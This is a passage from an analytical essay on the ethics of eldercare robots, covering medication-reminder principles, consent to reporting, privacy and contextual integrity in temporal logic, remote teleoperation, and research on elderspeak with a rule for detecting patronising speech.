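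Anderson and Anderson rejected the simpler method of adding up weighted scores because they had earlier proved that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact.

### The learned principle and two tablets

For medicine reminders, the program and an ethicist arrived at three duties: minimise harm, scored from −1 to 1; maximise benefit, from −2 to 2; and respect autonomy, from −1 to 1. In the principle they learned, Δ stands for the score of notifying minus the score of not notifying. Notifying is preferable if

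$$\Delta\text{min harm}\ge 1$$

$$\text{or}\quad \Delta\text{max benefit}\ge 3$$

$$\text{or}\quad \Delta\text{min harm}\ge -1 \;\land\; \Delta\text{max benefit}\ge -3 \;\land\; \Delta\text{max autonomy}\ge -1$$

Under the first clause, the robot notifies if doing so scores at least one point better on harm. Under the second, it notifies if the benefit is at least three points greater. The third applies when notifying is not much worse on any duty.

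Suppose Nora refuses a heart tablet and will come to harm without it. On the duties concerning harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order, notifying the nurse scores (1, 0, −1) and not notifying the nurse scores (−1, 0, 1). Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives (2, 0, −2), which satisfies the first clause, so the robot notifies the nurse.

Now suppose the tablet would only make her a little more comfortable. Notifying scores (0, 1, −1) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1), a difference of (0, 2, −2). The first clause fails because there is no harm to prevent, the second fails because it requires a difference of 3 and the difference is only 2, and the third fails on autonomy. With the two actions swapped, the difference is (0, −2, 2), which satisfies the third clause, so not notifying is preferable. The third clause therefore lets the robot accept a refusal when the person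 loses little by refusing.

These answers seem right for someone whose capacity is in doubt. The first is more debatable for someone who is plainly competent. If notifying scores two points better on harm, the first clause is satisfied, whatever the autonomy score. A woman who has read the leaflet, talked to her doctor and decided to stop taking her tablets would get the same response as someone who thinks the tablets are sweets. The Andersons used the same method to learn a principle for health workers, under which they should challenge a patient's decision only if it "isn't fully autonomous" and the consequences are bad enough. The three-clause principle for robots has no condition about whether the decision is fully autonomous.

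### Two robots that used the method

The Andersons put a principle of this kind into a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do.

The robot's successor compares all the actions it could take at a given moment. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical version, and *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains how it decides. The robot first represents its situation as ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low, whether a reminder is due and whether the person has refused medicine. A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, uses these facts to score each of six actions on each of seven duties. A learned principle with ten clauses then ranks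 the actions, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, gives a table of scores for which the robot chooses to remind the patient. It does so because reminding honours a commitment, even though reminding scores −1 on doing good to the patient. These scores would therefore not need to change if a trial found that the robot's reminders made no difference to how many doses people took. Such a trial would have to count the tablets left in the tray, in homes with and without the robot, because counting acknowledged reminders would treat Nora's "yes, yes" as a success. It would also have to separate people who forget from those who refuse, because only people who forget need reminding.

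The scores change once the person refuses after a reminder. Liao and colleagues score and rank the actions as follows. The other two duties, which concern lack of interaction and long periods without moving, score zero throughout.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
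| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

"Warn" means telling Nora that the robot will notify an overseer if she refuses. It ranks above notifying because it intrudes less on her autonomy and does equally well on everything else. This choice has some merit, since Nora learns about the report before her nurse does and gets a chance to explain herself. But a competent adult may hear the warning as a threat, and the robot gives it before trying anything gentler. Reminding her again ranks last, although respondents to Vanderelst and Willems's survey found a repeated request very acceptable whatever the illness.

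The closest the robot can come to accepting her refusal is "seek task", in which it goes off to wait for something else to do. This action scores 0 for respecting autonomy, whereas not notifying scored 1 in the Andersons' earlier example. Even if it scored 2, warning her would still rank above leaving her alone, because the clause that puts warning first requires at least one extra point on harm and sets no limit on the loss of autonomy.

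If every action scored 0 on harm, which seems right for a vitamin, the same ten clauses would put "seek task" first and the robot would leave her alone. But the ten yes-or-no facts don't cover which medicine she has refused, how many doses she has missed or what she has said about it, so the decision tree has to give the vitamin and the heart tablet the same scores. This is fairly easy to fix, since a pharmacist could supply a list of critical drugs. It would be just as easy to add a yes-or-no fact for "she understands what she is refusing", but nobody knows how the robot should decide whether it is true.

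### Who decides the scores?

Both systems rely on an ethicist's judgement. For GenEth, the ethicist scores the example cases. For the later robot, the project's own ethicist supplied the examples from which the team built the decision tree. This makes the robot easier to check, because a reviewer can trace every clause to the cases behind it. Liao and colleagues go further and represent the robot's choice as a set of arguments that attack one another, so that the robot can cite the clause that made warning preferable to notifying. A reviewer can follow the reasoning from the scores to the action, but still has to trust the scores themselves.

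Those scores are very coarse. On a harm scale from −1 to 1, a day's headache and a stroke can both score −1. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth widens a scale when it can't tell two cases apart, as it did in their assisted driving example. But the ethicist must then make finer judgements, such as whether a week of swollen ankles is a 2 or a 3, and under the three-clause principle a one-point difference can change the result. Suppose a tablet brings only benefits, and notifying scores two points worse on autonomy. The robot keeps quiet if notifying scores two points better on benefit, and notifies if it scores four points better. At three points, each action passes when compared with the other, so the principle gives no reason to choose either.

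Risk creates a similar difficulty. Anderson and Anderson treat probability as something that affects a score, not as a separate feature. Somebody must therefore score a one per cent chance of a stroke and a near-certain headache on the same short scale. This is probably the hardest ethical judgement in the whole case, and it is made before the principle is applied.

The method also depends on ethicists agreeing. Anderson and Anderson expect them to, because they think people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. This expectation has some support, since five ethicists, including the project's own, matched the program in 123 of 140 answers. Where ethicists genuinely disagree, the Andersons say machines should not make the decision.

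Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that not choosing is itself a choice. This is a serious problem for a reminder robot because, after Nora says no, the robot will either tell someone or not, and switching it off amounts to not telling. The Andersons' ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. The Andersons think a machine is less likely to be used for that decision, but a robot that asks Nora again after a firm refusal is doing much the same thing as a health worker who tries again.

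Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are good data. They cite a review suggesting that ethicists are no more reliable than other people, though they admit that it compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't study their intuitions directly. They also object to giving autonomy any numerical value. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If each shareholder gains one point, the manager's autonomy must be worth more than ten thousand points to protect her, but if there were only one shareholder, two points would be enough. It makes little sense for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it. Hooker and Kim concede that this problem does not arise in the medicine case, where only the patient benefits.

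### Asking her beforehand

Their alternative begins by denying that a report violates autonomy at all. For Hooker and Kim, one agent violates another's autonomy by interfering with her plans of action. Nora may prefer that the nurse not know, but a preference is not a plan, and she can still leave the tablet in the tray after the nurse has heard about it. The matter changes if the report has consequences, for example if a care home withdraws privileges from residents who refuse medicine. Even then there is no violation if she gave informed consent to the arrangement. They arrive at a rule that looks like this in simplified form:

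$$\text{consented}(p)\land\neg\text{took}(p)\Rightarrow\text{report}(p)$$

If person *p* has consented to reports and has not taken the medicine on time, the robot reports it.

Their definition of autonomy seems too narrow for a home. Control over your life surely includes some control over who hears about your health, and a person who expects a phone call from her son after every refusal is under pressure even if nobody stops her from doing anything. But the rule can work without the definition. It is exact, it needs no score for autonomy, and a reviewer can compare the robot's reports with a signed form. The robot still has to detect whether she took the tablet, and an empty tray doesn't prove that she did.

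Most of the ethical questions then have to be settled in a conversation before the robot arrives. Hooker and Kim say that staff should discuss the matter with the patient instead of handing her a pile of papers, and that she must have realistic alternatives. If Nora's son won't support her living at home unless she agrees to the reports, she probably has no realistic alternative. Staff and patient could also settle questions that the Andersons' scores leave to an ethicist, such as which drugs the reports cover, how many missed doses lead to a report and who receives it.

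No conversation will cover everything, which is one reason why Ramanayake and Nallur let their simulated reminder robot practise pro-social rule bending (PSRB), setting a rule aside in a particular case for the benefit of others. Nora may also change her mind. She might agree in January to reports about her blood pressure tablets, then tell the robot to stop reporting in June, after weeks of dizziness. Letting her cancel at any moment would mean the agreement couldn't protect her on a day when she is confused, but never letting her cancel would take away a right that other adults keep. She could instead be free to cancel at any time except during a refusal, and the robot would tell the nurse that the reports had stopped. Nora might have preferred to keep the cancellation private, but the nurse would not learn which tablets she had left in the tray.

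## What may a robot watch, and whom may it tell?

Nora can decide in advance which missed tablets her robot reports and to whom. But a robot that can see the tablet tray can also see what she is wearing, who is visiting and which letters are on the table. The instruction "respect her privacy" has to cover all of this, but it gives a programmer very little to start from.

### Watching, recording and reporting

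A robot observes Nora when it uses its live camera image, for instance to steer around her chair. It records her when it keeps the image or something inferred from it, such as the time she got up. It reports on her when it passes any of this to another person. She could reasonably accept one of these and refuse another, for example by letting the robot watch for falls as long as it stores no video.

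ARIIA's *privacy and safety*, an Australian summary of research on older people, suggests that people dislike video cameras partly because a stranger could be watching through them. Many older adults worried that robots could watch people, but found it useful that a robot could call the emergency services.

A fixed camera covers only part of a room, so a resident can learn where its view ends and change clothes somewhere else. A mobile robot carries its camera around the home, so the resident has no such place unless a rule creates one. But unlike a fixed camera, a robot can knock, turn around or wait in the hall.

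People may be less careful around a robot than around a camera. Caine, Šabanović and Carter, in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, compared a camera, a stationary robot and a mobile robot in an experiment with older adults. According to *Privacy at Home* (2020), the participants did the most to protect their privacy in front of the camera. Perhaps they minded the robots less, or perhaps they forgot that the robots could see them. The second explanation would be worrying, because people who forget that a robot has a camera can't protect their privacy from it.

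### Callers at the door

Ramanayake and Nallur set their first telepresence scenario in a care home. A caller steers a robot into the common room, where several residents are sitting together. The resident he is calling may not want an outsider to see her in company, and the others may not want to appear on his screen. A care organisation that uses the robot for remote care might let a doctor steer it into the room, while one that uses it for family calls might put the residents' privacy first. Whether the robot should enter could also depend on whether everyone in the room had agreed beforehand.

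Ramanayake and Nallur describe this as a conflict between the residents' privacy and the caller's autonomy, which overstates a son's claim. Keeping him out of a room where other residents are present hardly reduces his control over his own life. A doctor has a better claim, but it is based on the patient's well-being rather than the doctor's autonomy. In either case, the robot could wait in the corridor and tell the resident that she has a call, which would delay the caller by a minute or two.

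The caller's role matters even more in a private room. When the resident takes a call while visiting a bedridden patient, Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that a privacy-focused robot should stop a relative from entering. They then ask what it should do if the caller is the resident's doctor. It should probably stop him too, because he is not the bedridden patient's doctor and has no more reason to see her than the relative has. The robot therefore needs to know whose doctor the caller is, which a caller ID that reads "doctor" doesn't show.

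Residents also differ on how a robot should enter their rooms. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), some were content for a robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. A designer can easily make this a setting for each resident.

### Following a user and approaching a sleeper

In another scenario, a monitoring robot follows its user to a bedridden patient's room. It would film the patient if it went in, but it gets no information about its user if it stays outside. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that the robot wait outside for about as long as such a visit usually lasts and then enter. They would count the user's poor health or memory as a reason to go in.

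The compromise is easy to program, but the bedridden patient has as much reason to object after forty minutes as after five, and the two of them may just be having a good conversation. If the robot can call a care worker, it doesn't need to enter. But an unnecessary call may take the worker away from someone who needs help more, so the best choice depends on how busy the staff are. A less disruptive alternative is to knock and ask through the door whether everything is all right.

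In the last scenario, the robot watches its user at night from the far side of her room because she does not consent to close-up filming while she sleeps. It detects an unusual movement but can't reliably tell from that distance whether anything is wrong. Moving closer would give it a better reading but would break the agreement. Ramanayake and Nallur note that a history of heart trouble or sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, might change what some users expect.

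Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, showed 149 people still images from a robot as it approached faces, passports, credit cards and private chats. Each image came in four resolutions, from 384 × 384 pixels down to 8 × 8. Participants chose the highest resolution at which the image seemed to contain no private information. The most common answer was 32 × 32 from more than three metres away and 16 × 16 at about a metre. At less than half a metre, most answers were 16 × 16 or 8 × 8.

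Huang and colleagues propose a setting that lowers the resolution as the robot comes closer. That would work well for a robot passing a desk, but the robot in the bedroom approaches because it needs more detail. The participants in their study were about 27 on average, and none of the images showed a sleeping person, so an older user might choose differently. A different sensor may work better than a different rule. ARIIA reports that people consider heart-rate monitors less invasive than cameras, and with one the robot could determine whether to call for help without crossing the room.

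### Contextual integrity

In all these cases, who would receive the information, and on what terms, matters more than whether it is "private". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of contextual integrity on this idea. Under this theory, privacy is respected when information flows as the norms of its setting allow. Nissenbaum (2007) gives the confidentiality rules of medicine and law as examples of such norms.

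A norm of this kind has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. The condition might be that the subject consents, or that the recipient keeps the information confidential. Suppose the robot (sender) tells Nora's nurse (recipient) that Nora (subject) has fallen (type), as Nora agreed it could (condition). This seems acceptable. It probably wouldn't be if only the recipient changed, to a neighbour, or only the information changed, to what Nora was wearing when she fell.

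The theory is less useful in settings without settled norms. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) accepts that when no norm governs a flow of information, it may be indeterminate whether the flow is appropriate. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) makes a more serious objection, that a theory based on established norms cannot find fault with a practice once it has become normal. By that reasoning, the theory could not fault care homes for filming residents' bedrooms if they all did it.

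Nissenbaum has a partial reply, because her theory also includes a way to evaluate new flows. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice devices, explains that evaluating a flow means judging what it contributes to the purpose and values of its setting. Filming bedrooms could fail that test however common it became. But the evaluation needs human judgement, and the logic computer scientists have built covers only the norms.

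### A care norm in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses privacy norms in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. This gives a condition such as "she agreed beforehand" an exact meaning, and standard procedures can check whether a series of actions complied with the norms.

Barth and colleagues distinguish positive norms, which allow a transfer, from negative norms, which restrict it. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, combine them like this:

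$$(\varphi_1^+\lor\dots\lor\varphi_n^+)\land(\varphi_1^-\land\dots\land\varphi_m^-)$$

At least one positive norm must allow the transfer, and the transfer must satisfy every negative norm that applies. If no positive norm covers neighbours, the robot doesn't tell them anything.

Take the norm that the robot may tell a son or daughter about a fall only if the user has agreed or cannot respond. In this style, it becomes:

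$$\begin{aligned}\text{always }\forall p,q,m\,[\,&\text{send}(\text{robot},p,m)\land\text{tagged}(m,q,\text{fall})\\&\land\text{inrole}(p,\text{childOf}(q))\\&\rightarrow\text{once agrees}(q,p)\lor\text{unresponsive}(q)\,]\end{aligned}$$

In words, whenever the robot sends person *p* a message *m* that *q* has fallen, and *p* is *q*'s child, either *q* agreed earlier that *p* could hear about falls or *q* is unresponsive now. The formula includes all five parameters, and its last line is the condition of transfer.

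The formula has a flaw that the English sentence hides. If Nora agreed in January and changed her mind in June, "once agrees" is still true in July. The programmer needs a different condition:

$$\neg\text{withdraws}(q,p)\ \text{since}\ \text{agrees}(q,p)$$

This is true only if she agreed and has not withdrawn her agreement since.

Even the corrected norm only restricts reports, so a robot that left Nora on the floor and told nobody would comply with it. The duty to get help needs its own rule. There should probably also be a rule about what happens afterwards. Datta and colleagues describe a provision in American health privacy law that lets a hospital list a patient in its directory without first offering a choice if, for instance, the patient is in a coma. The hospital must then tell the patient and offer the choice when it becomes practicable. A robot could likewise tell Nora, once she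 responds, that it has called her son. This rule would need a deadline to be checkable. If it required the robot to tell her only "eventually", nobody could ever show that the robot had broken it, because the robot might still tell her later.

Datta and colleagues also deal with incomplete records. Their program marks each condition as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can from the log, and returns the rest for a person to examine. They ran it on simulated logs against the entire main American health privacy rule, so the method can handle far more than one norm about falls.

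Suppose Nora withdrew her agreement in June and the robot called her son in July. The log records who received the message, what it was about and when she withdrew. The remaining condition is whether she was unresponsive. The robot may have recorded thirty seconds of silence, but perhaps she had taken out her hearing aid and couldn't hear the robot. Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, calls roles, data types and times "black-and-white" concepts, and purposes and beliefs "grey" ones. In a home, unresponsiveness has a definite meaning but is hard for a machine to detect.

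Recipients pass all three tests fairly easily, because a contact list can be exact and a log can record who received each message. Data types pass when the robot sends a short message such as "fall, kitchen, 15:04". Video is harder, because a clip of the fall may also show the neighbour, an unpaid bill and Nora's nightdress, and one tag won't cover all of them.

### What care workers and medical staff thought

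While designing Dori, a Korean care robot that looks like a teddy bear, Kim, Choi and colleagues (*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, 2022) asked 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff about such cases. The care workers had about seven years' experience on average, and the medical staff about fourteen.

In the first dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so the robot can monitor him, but he does not want it to watch him undress. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

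| A higher score means | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Observing him is treatment, not an injury to dignity | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| Filming him does not injure his dignity | 5.23 | 3.96 |
| He or his guardian may change the settings | 4.86 | 5.08 |
| The robot should stop filming at once if he asks | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Detecting falls matters more than privacy | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Telling family about his bowel movements and health does not infringe his privacy | 5.82 | 4.72 |

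Both groups were more comfortable with observation than with filming, so designers have good reason to treat the two separately. They differed most on whether the robot should stop at once when directly asked to. Medical staff tended to think it should, while care workers leaned slightly the other way. Kim and colleagues suggest that care workers see observing and filming as part of their job, like giving medicine or keeping records.

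These differences are tentative. Four of the six reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for asking six questions. Care workers also disagreed widely among themselves about stopping. Some questions were leading. The one about filming, for example, began by reminding participants that the robot is not a person.

In the second dilemma, Mr K refuses his lunchtime medicine because it makes him very sleepy, and the robot keeps following him around and telling him to take it. The groups gave nearly the same ratings, opposing stopping at the first refusal (3.09 and 3.20) and leaning towards stopping after about three prompts (4.82 and 4.80). Kim and colleagues therefore made Dori stop after three prompts and send a record to Mr K's family and medical staff.

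Dori's designers based its ethical settings on the care workers' answers because the robot takes over part of the workers' job. That is a good reason to ask care workers what the job requires, but a weaker one to let them decide how long a man must put up with a camera. No older people took part, and the designers assumed that older people have the same goals as their families.

Dori's technical solution is better. Its software reduces the camera image to the positions of the user's joints, and the user can set it to record only events such as falls, without storing any pictures. This solves most of the recording problem, but the camera still points at Mr A, and he has to trust the software to discard the images. When a user says "Turn off the camera", Dori first explains why monitoring is necessary and asks for confirmation, then stops at the second "no". During some care tasks it may ask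 up to three times. Asking again protects against mishearing, but the camera stays on during the explanation, when Mr A may already be undressed.

### The person behind the camera

Some home robots let a stranger look through the camera during normal operation. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reports that NEO, 1X's humanoid robot for household chores, should reach American homes at the end of 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the operator, who works for 1X, sees and hears the home through the robot.

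SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes the safeguards. The owner has to schedule each session and then let the operator connect, by voice or phone. While the operator is connected, rings of light on the robot's head change colour. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to let the owner mark rooms as off limits. But SMARTmania points out that blurring people does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring also does not mask the sound of a private conversation.

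Contextual integrity helps to separate two flows of information. An operator sees the kitchen in order to load the dishwasher, much as a human cleaner would. 1X also uses what happens in the session to train its software, which owners can decline, according to SMARTmania. Nora might well accept the first flow and refuse the second, but both depend on the owner's permission. If her son bought the robot, he may hold the account that lets the operator in. The coloured lights would then show Nora that somebody was watching without giving her any way to stop it.

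Visitors have even less control. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) discusses "bystanders", people whose data a device collects although they neither own nor really control it. Guests and domestic workers are typical examples. A home care worker may not know that an operator is watching her wash a client, and if she does, she may be afraid to complain to the family that employs her.

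### Consent that changes

People mostly want controls that engineers know how to build. Participants in *Is it always watching?* (2025) asked for clear signals that a home robot was collecting data, switches for individual sensors, and ways to review and delete stored data. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, a survey of 825 people that included 201 older adults worried about their own memory, most respondents considered all five control options very or extremely important. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers and families agreed on where the prototype could go. The researchers also limited its photographs and gave the families privacy switches, but some participants still found it intrusive.

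A switch passes all three tests because its meaning is exact, the robot can detect its position, and a log can show whether the camera was off. Consent is harder because it may change when nobody touches the switch. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* notes that consent is rarely a one-time event, since a person's memory may decline, staff rotate and relatives visit. Nora may agree to monitoring in the morning, resent it by evening and forget the next day that she agreed. The formula for falls treats agreement as given at a particular time and lasting until she withdraws it, so it can't represent these changes unless she says something the robot recognises as a withdrawal.

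Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, translated users' privacy expectations into rules that a program can check. Such rules could give a new robot sensible defaults, but most people's expectations are only weak evidence of what Nora wants tonight.

The robot could ask her every time, but the questions would become a nuisance, and if her memory is failing, the robot would be relying on the ability that is in doubt. Choosing between what she says now and her original consent raises the same problem as letting her cancel the reports about her medicine.

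When Nora's wishes are unclear, it seems better to narrow the monitoring. If she tells the robot in the evening to stop watching her, it could turn off its camera at once and leave fall detection to a sensor in a wristband. Her nurse could ask her about the request the next morning, when she is rested. If she also takes off the wristband, she may be refusing fall detection, or the strap may itch.

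## Can a robot talk without patronising or deceiving?

Nora's robot could follow every rule about its camera and still insult her by saying, "Let's drink our water now, sweetie." Gerontologists call this elderspeak, speech to older people that resembles baby talk. A considerate robot should avoid both elderspeak and telling people things that aren't true, though human carers often do both out of kindness.

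### Which features sound patronising?

Elderspeak is easier to measure than most ethical faults. Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023), in *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful*, used a coding scheme with eleven features, including endearments such as "sweetie", "our" in place of "your", minimisers such as "just", tag questions such as "shall we?", exaggerated praise and exaggerated prosody (roughly, a sing-song voice). Thirty-one older adults listened to 41 clips of staff caring for hospital patients with dementia and rated how patronising each clip sounded, from 1 to 5. Neutral clips averaged 1.7 and clips with elderspeak between 2.1 and 2.9, depending on the feature. Every feature except exaggerated praise sounded significantly more patronising than neutral speech, and praise sounded more patronising when the speaker also used a sing-song voice.

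Even the worst of these averages is below the midpoint of the scale, so listeners found most elderspeak mildly patronising. With 41 clips spread over about twenty categories, some results probably depend on one or two recordings.

García argues in *The two faces of elderspeak* (2026) that speech becomes patronising through a combination of cues. He holds that a short, simple sentence helps the listener if the voice is neutral, but in a sing-song voice it suggests that the speaker thinks the listener is incompetent. The ratings only partly support him. Most features sounded patronising even without the sing-song voice, and short words sounded less patronising with it.

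García argues more broadly that some older people need others to adjust their speech. He cites studies in which shorter sentences helped older people follow instructions, and repetition and fuller explanations helped them understand. Healthy older adults tend to know more words than younger adults but process them more slowly, so he expects a slower pace to help them more than a simpler vocabulary would. People with dementia may need both. But *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020), a review of 83 articles, found conflicting results on whether elderspeak helps or hinders comprehension, partly because studies define it differently.

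Nora, a retired chemistry teacher, may want her robot to speak more slowly, but it doesn't need to avoid the word "anticoagulant". Repeating a sentence when she asks is the safest adjustment, because she has said she wants it.

### Elderspeak and resistance to care

Elderspeak may make people with dementia more likely to resist care. Williams, Herman and colleagues (2009), in *Elderspeak Communication*, studied 80 videotaped care episodes involving 20 nursing-home residents with dementia. According to University of Kansas Medical Center's *Baby Talk is NOT for Older Adults*, the researchers coded the recordings frame by frame, noting whether staff were using elderspeak, talking normally or saying nothing, and when residents resisted care, for instance by turning away, screaming or saying no. Residents were nearly twice as likely to resist during elderspeak as during normal talk. When staff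 were silent, residents were more likely to resist than during normal talk, but less likely than during elderspeak.

This was an observational study, so a painful or frightening task could have caused both the baby talk and the resistance. Pain does seem to matter in hospitals. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Elderspeak communication and pain severity as modifiable factors to rejection of care*, recorded 88 encounters between 16 patients with dementia and 53 nursing staff. Nearly all the encounters contained some elderspeak, and patients rejected care in almost half of them. A 10% decrease in elderspeak was associated with 77% lower odds of rejection (plausible range 32% to 97%), and a one-point decrease in pain severity with 73% lower odds.

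A trial of staff training provides better evidence. Williams's team developed Changing Talk, a course of three one-hour sessions in which nursing assistants watched recordings of good and bad communication. *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to the course or a control group and filmed 42 pairs of staff and residents. On average, elderspeak fell from 34.6% to 21.0% and resistance from 35.7% to 20.4%. Most of the improvement remained three months later.

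The course itself accounted for a drop of about 12 percentage points in elderspeak. Each 10-point drop in elderspeak was associated with about 4 points less resistance, so if elderspeak causes resistance, the course reduced resistance by about 5 points by changing how staff spoke. *Developing and Testing Remote Implementation for the Changing Talk Online (CHATO)* reports large effects on endearments and on "we" in place of "you", the features a program can detect most easily.

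*The Impact of Person-Centered Communication Education on Nursing Home Regulatory Survey Outcomes* (Williams, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) gives early results for an online version of the course. The trial involved 142 homes, and inspectors visited 66 of them both before and after it. Before the trial, they cited 6 of the 31 homes in the training group and 9 of the 35 in the control group for relevant failings. Afterwards, they cited 2 in the training group and 11 in the control group. This is encouraging, but citations are a very indirect measure of how staff talk.

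Designers should not treat less resistance as the goal. These researchers count "no" as resistance to care, but a robot should usually respect it as a refusal. A robot that used charm to persuade every resident to bathe would do well on their measure. The findings matter because resistance may also be a complaint. Williams thinks that people who can't put a complaint into words may resist because they want others to treat them as adults, and a robot can do that without trying to get them to agree.

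### What is known about machines

Direct studies of how older people judge a robot that uses elderspeak are hard to find. *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023) examined a related question, whether older adults prefer a formal or an informal voice assistant. They preferred the informal one, which could remind them of friends and family. Making a robot formal is therefore probably the wrong way to stop it from being patronising.

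There is also little evidence on whether language models change their wording when told that a user is old, but related findings suggest that they might. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna-Pro gave about 300 images lower emotional ratings in an "older" condition than in a "young" one. The gap nearly doubled when the model reasoned step by step, and shrank to about a quarter with an interview-style prompt. A stated age can therefore affect a model's output, though rating pictures is very different from talking to Nora.

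The other finding, from *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), is that most of the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models introduced fewer new words in their replies than people did. If Nora jokingly calls her robot "dear", a model that echoes her may start calling her "dear" too. Imitation can also make a robot harder to understand. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) cites a study in which older adults used more pronouns than younger adults when telling a story. A robot that copied this habit might say "put it there" when "put the tablet in the tray" would be clearer.

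Researchers could test for elderspeak fairly cheaply by asking a model for the same hundred reminders with and without telling it the user's age, then having older people rate them without knowing which were which. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of older people's conversations with chatbots, shows that it is feasible to design tests for this group.

### A rule for one reminder

Suppose the robot could remind Nora about her tablet in either of these ways:

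- "Come on, sweetie, let's just take our tablet now, shall we?"
- "Nora, it's eight o'clock. Your blood pressure tablet is in the tray."

A programmer could write a rule that gives a sentence *u* one point for each of four features:

$$\text{score}(u)=\text{endearment}(u)+\text{we}(u)+\text{minimiser}(u)+\text{tag}(u)$$

Each term is 1 if the sentence contains a word or phrase from the relevant list, and 0 otherwise. The "we" list also includes "us", "our" and "let's". The robot may not say a sentence that scores 2 or more. This threshold reflects García's view that cues matter in combination. The first reminder scores 4 and the second scores 0.

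Now suppose the robot reads Nora a message: "Your sister writes, 'Happy birthday, darling, we all miss you.'" This scores 2, so the rule would keep Nora from hearing it. An exception for quotations would fix that, but it wouldn't help when Nora and the robot have been playing cards as partners and the robot says, "We've just won our third game, haven't we?" This scores 3, although "we" means both of them and "just" means a moment ago.

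The rule also misses some patronising sentences. "This leaflet is complicated, so I'll explain it to your son instead" scores 0, although it is more insulting than "sweetie". Longer word lists wouldn't help, because the sentence insults Nora by assuming she can't understand the leaflet. The phrase "despite her age" also uses only ordinary words, but it appears in the title of *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a paper on ageing stereotypes in stories written by language models.

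Deleting the flagged words doesn't make the first reminder respectful either, because it still orders Nora to take the tablet now. In Silver Century's *honey sweetie dearie the perils of elderspeak* (2025), Williams says that endearments soften a message that can be controlling. Tag questions can also conceal an order. *Words and Language Matter* criticises them for creating an illusion of choice, as when a clinician asks, "You don't want CPR? Do you?" A robot that has to respect refusals should be especially careful with "shall we?", because the phrase makes it awkward to say no. The second reminder gives Nora the facts and leaves the decision to her.

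This norm is in one respect easier to apply than the norms about bedrooms and cameras, because the robot has the exact text of its next sentence and the pitch settings of its voice, and can check both before it speaks. A reviewer can repeat the check later from the log. But if the robot blocks a sentence, it has to find a better one, because Williams and colleagues found that silence was also associated with more resistance than normal talk.

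### The listener matters too

The same words can be affectionate or patronising, depending on who says them. A Kansas City woman who began hearing "dear" and "honey" from waiters and cashiers in her sixties told the University of Kansas Medical Center that such words can be valid between loved ones but are otherwise demeaning. It is hard to say whether a robot counts as a loved one. Its maker may have given it the personality of a granddaughter, but Nora hasn't agreed to that relationship.

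García thinks that people in the early stages of dementia may find "we" and a sing-song voice patronising, while in the later stages the same cues may help hold their attention or prompt them to act. This is plausible but needs testing, since the residents who resisted elderspeak in Williams and colleagues' study also had dementia. A robot that switched to baby talk after a diagnosis could easily make things worse.

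Repetition can make an acceptable sentence patronising. Explaining how to open the pill bottle is helpful the first time, but repeating the explanation every morning to a woman who has been opening the bottle daily implies that she can't learn. A rule that scores one sentence at a time can't detect this. The robot would have to keep track of what it has already explained and whether she still needs the explanation.

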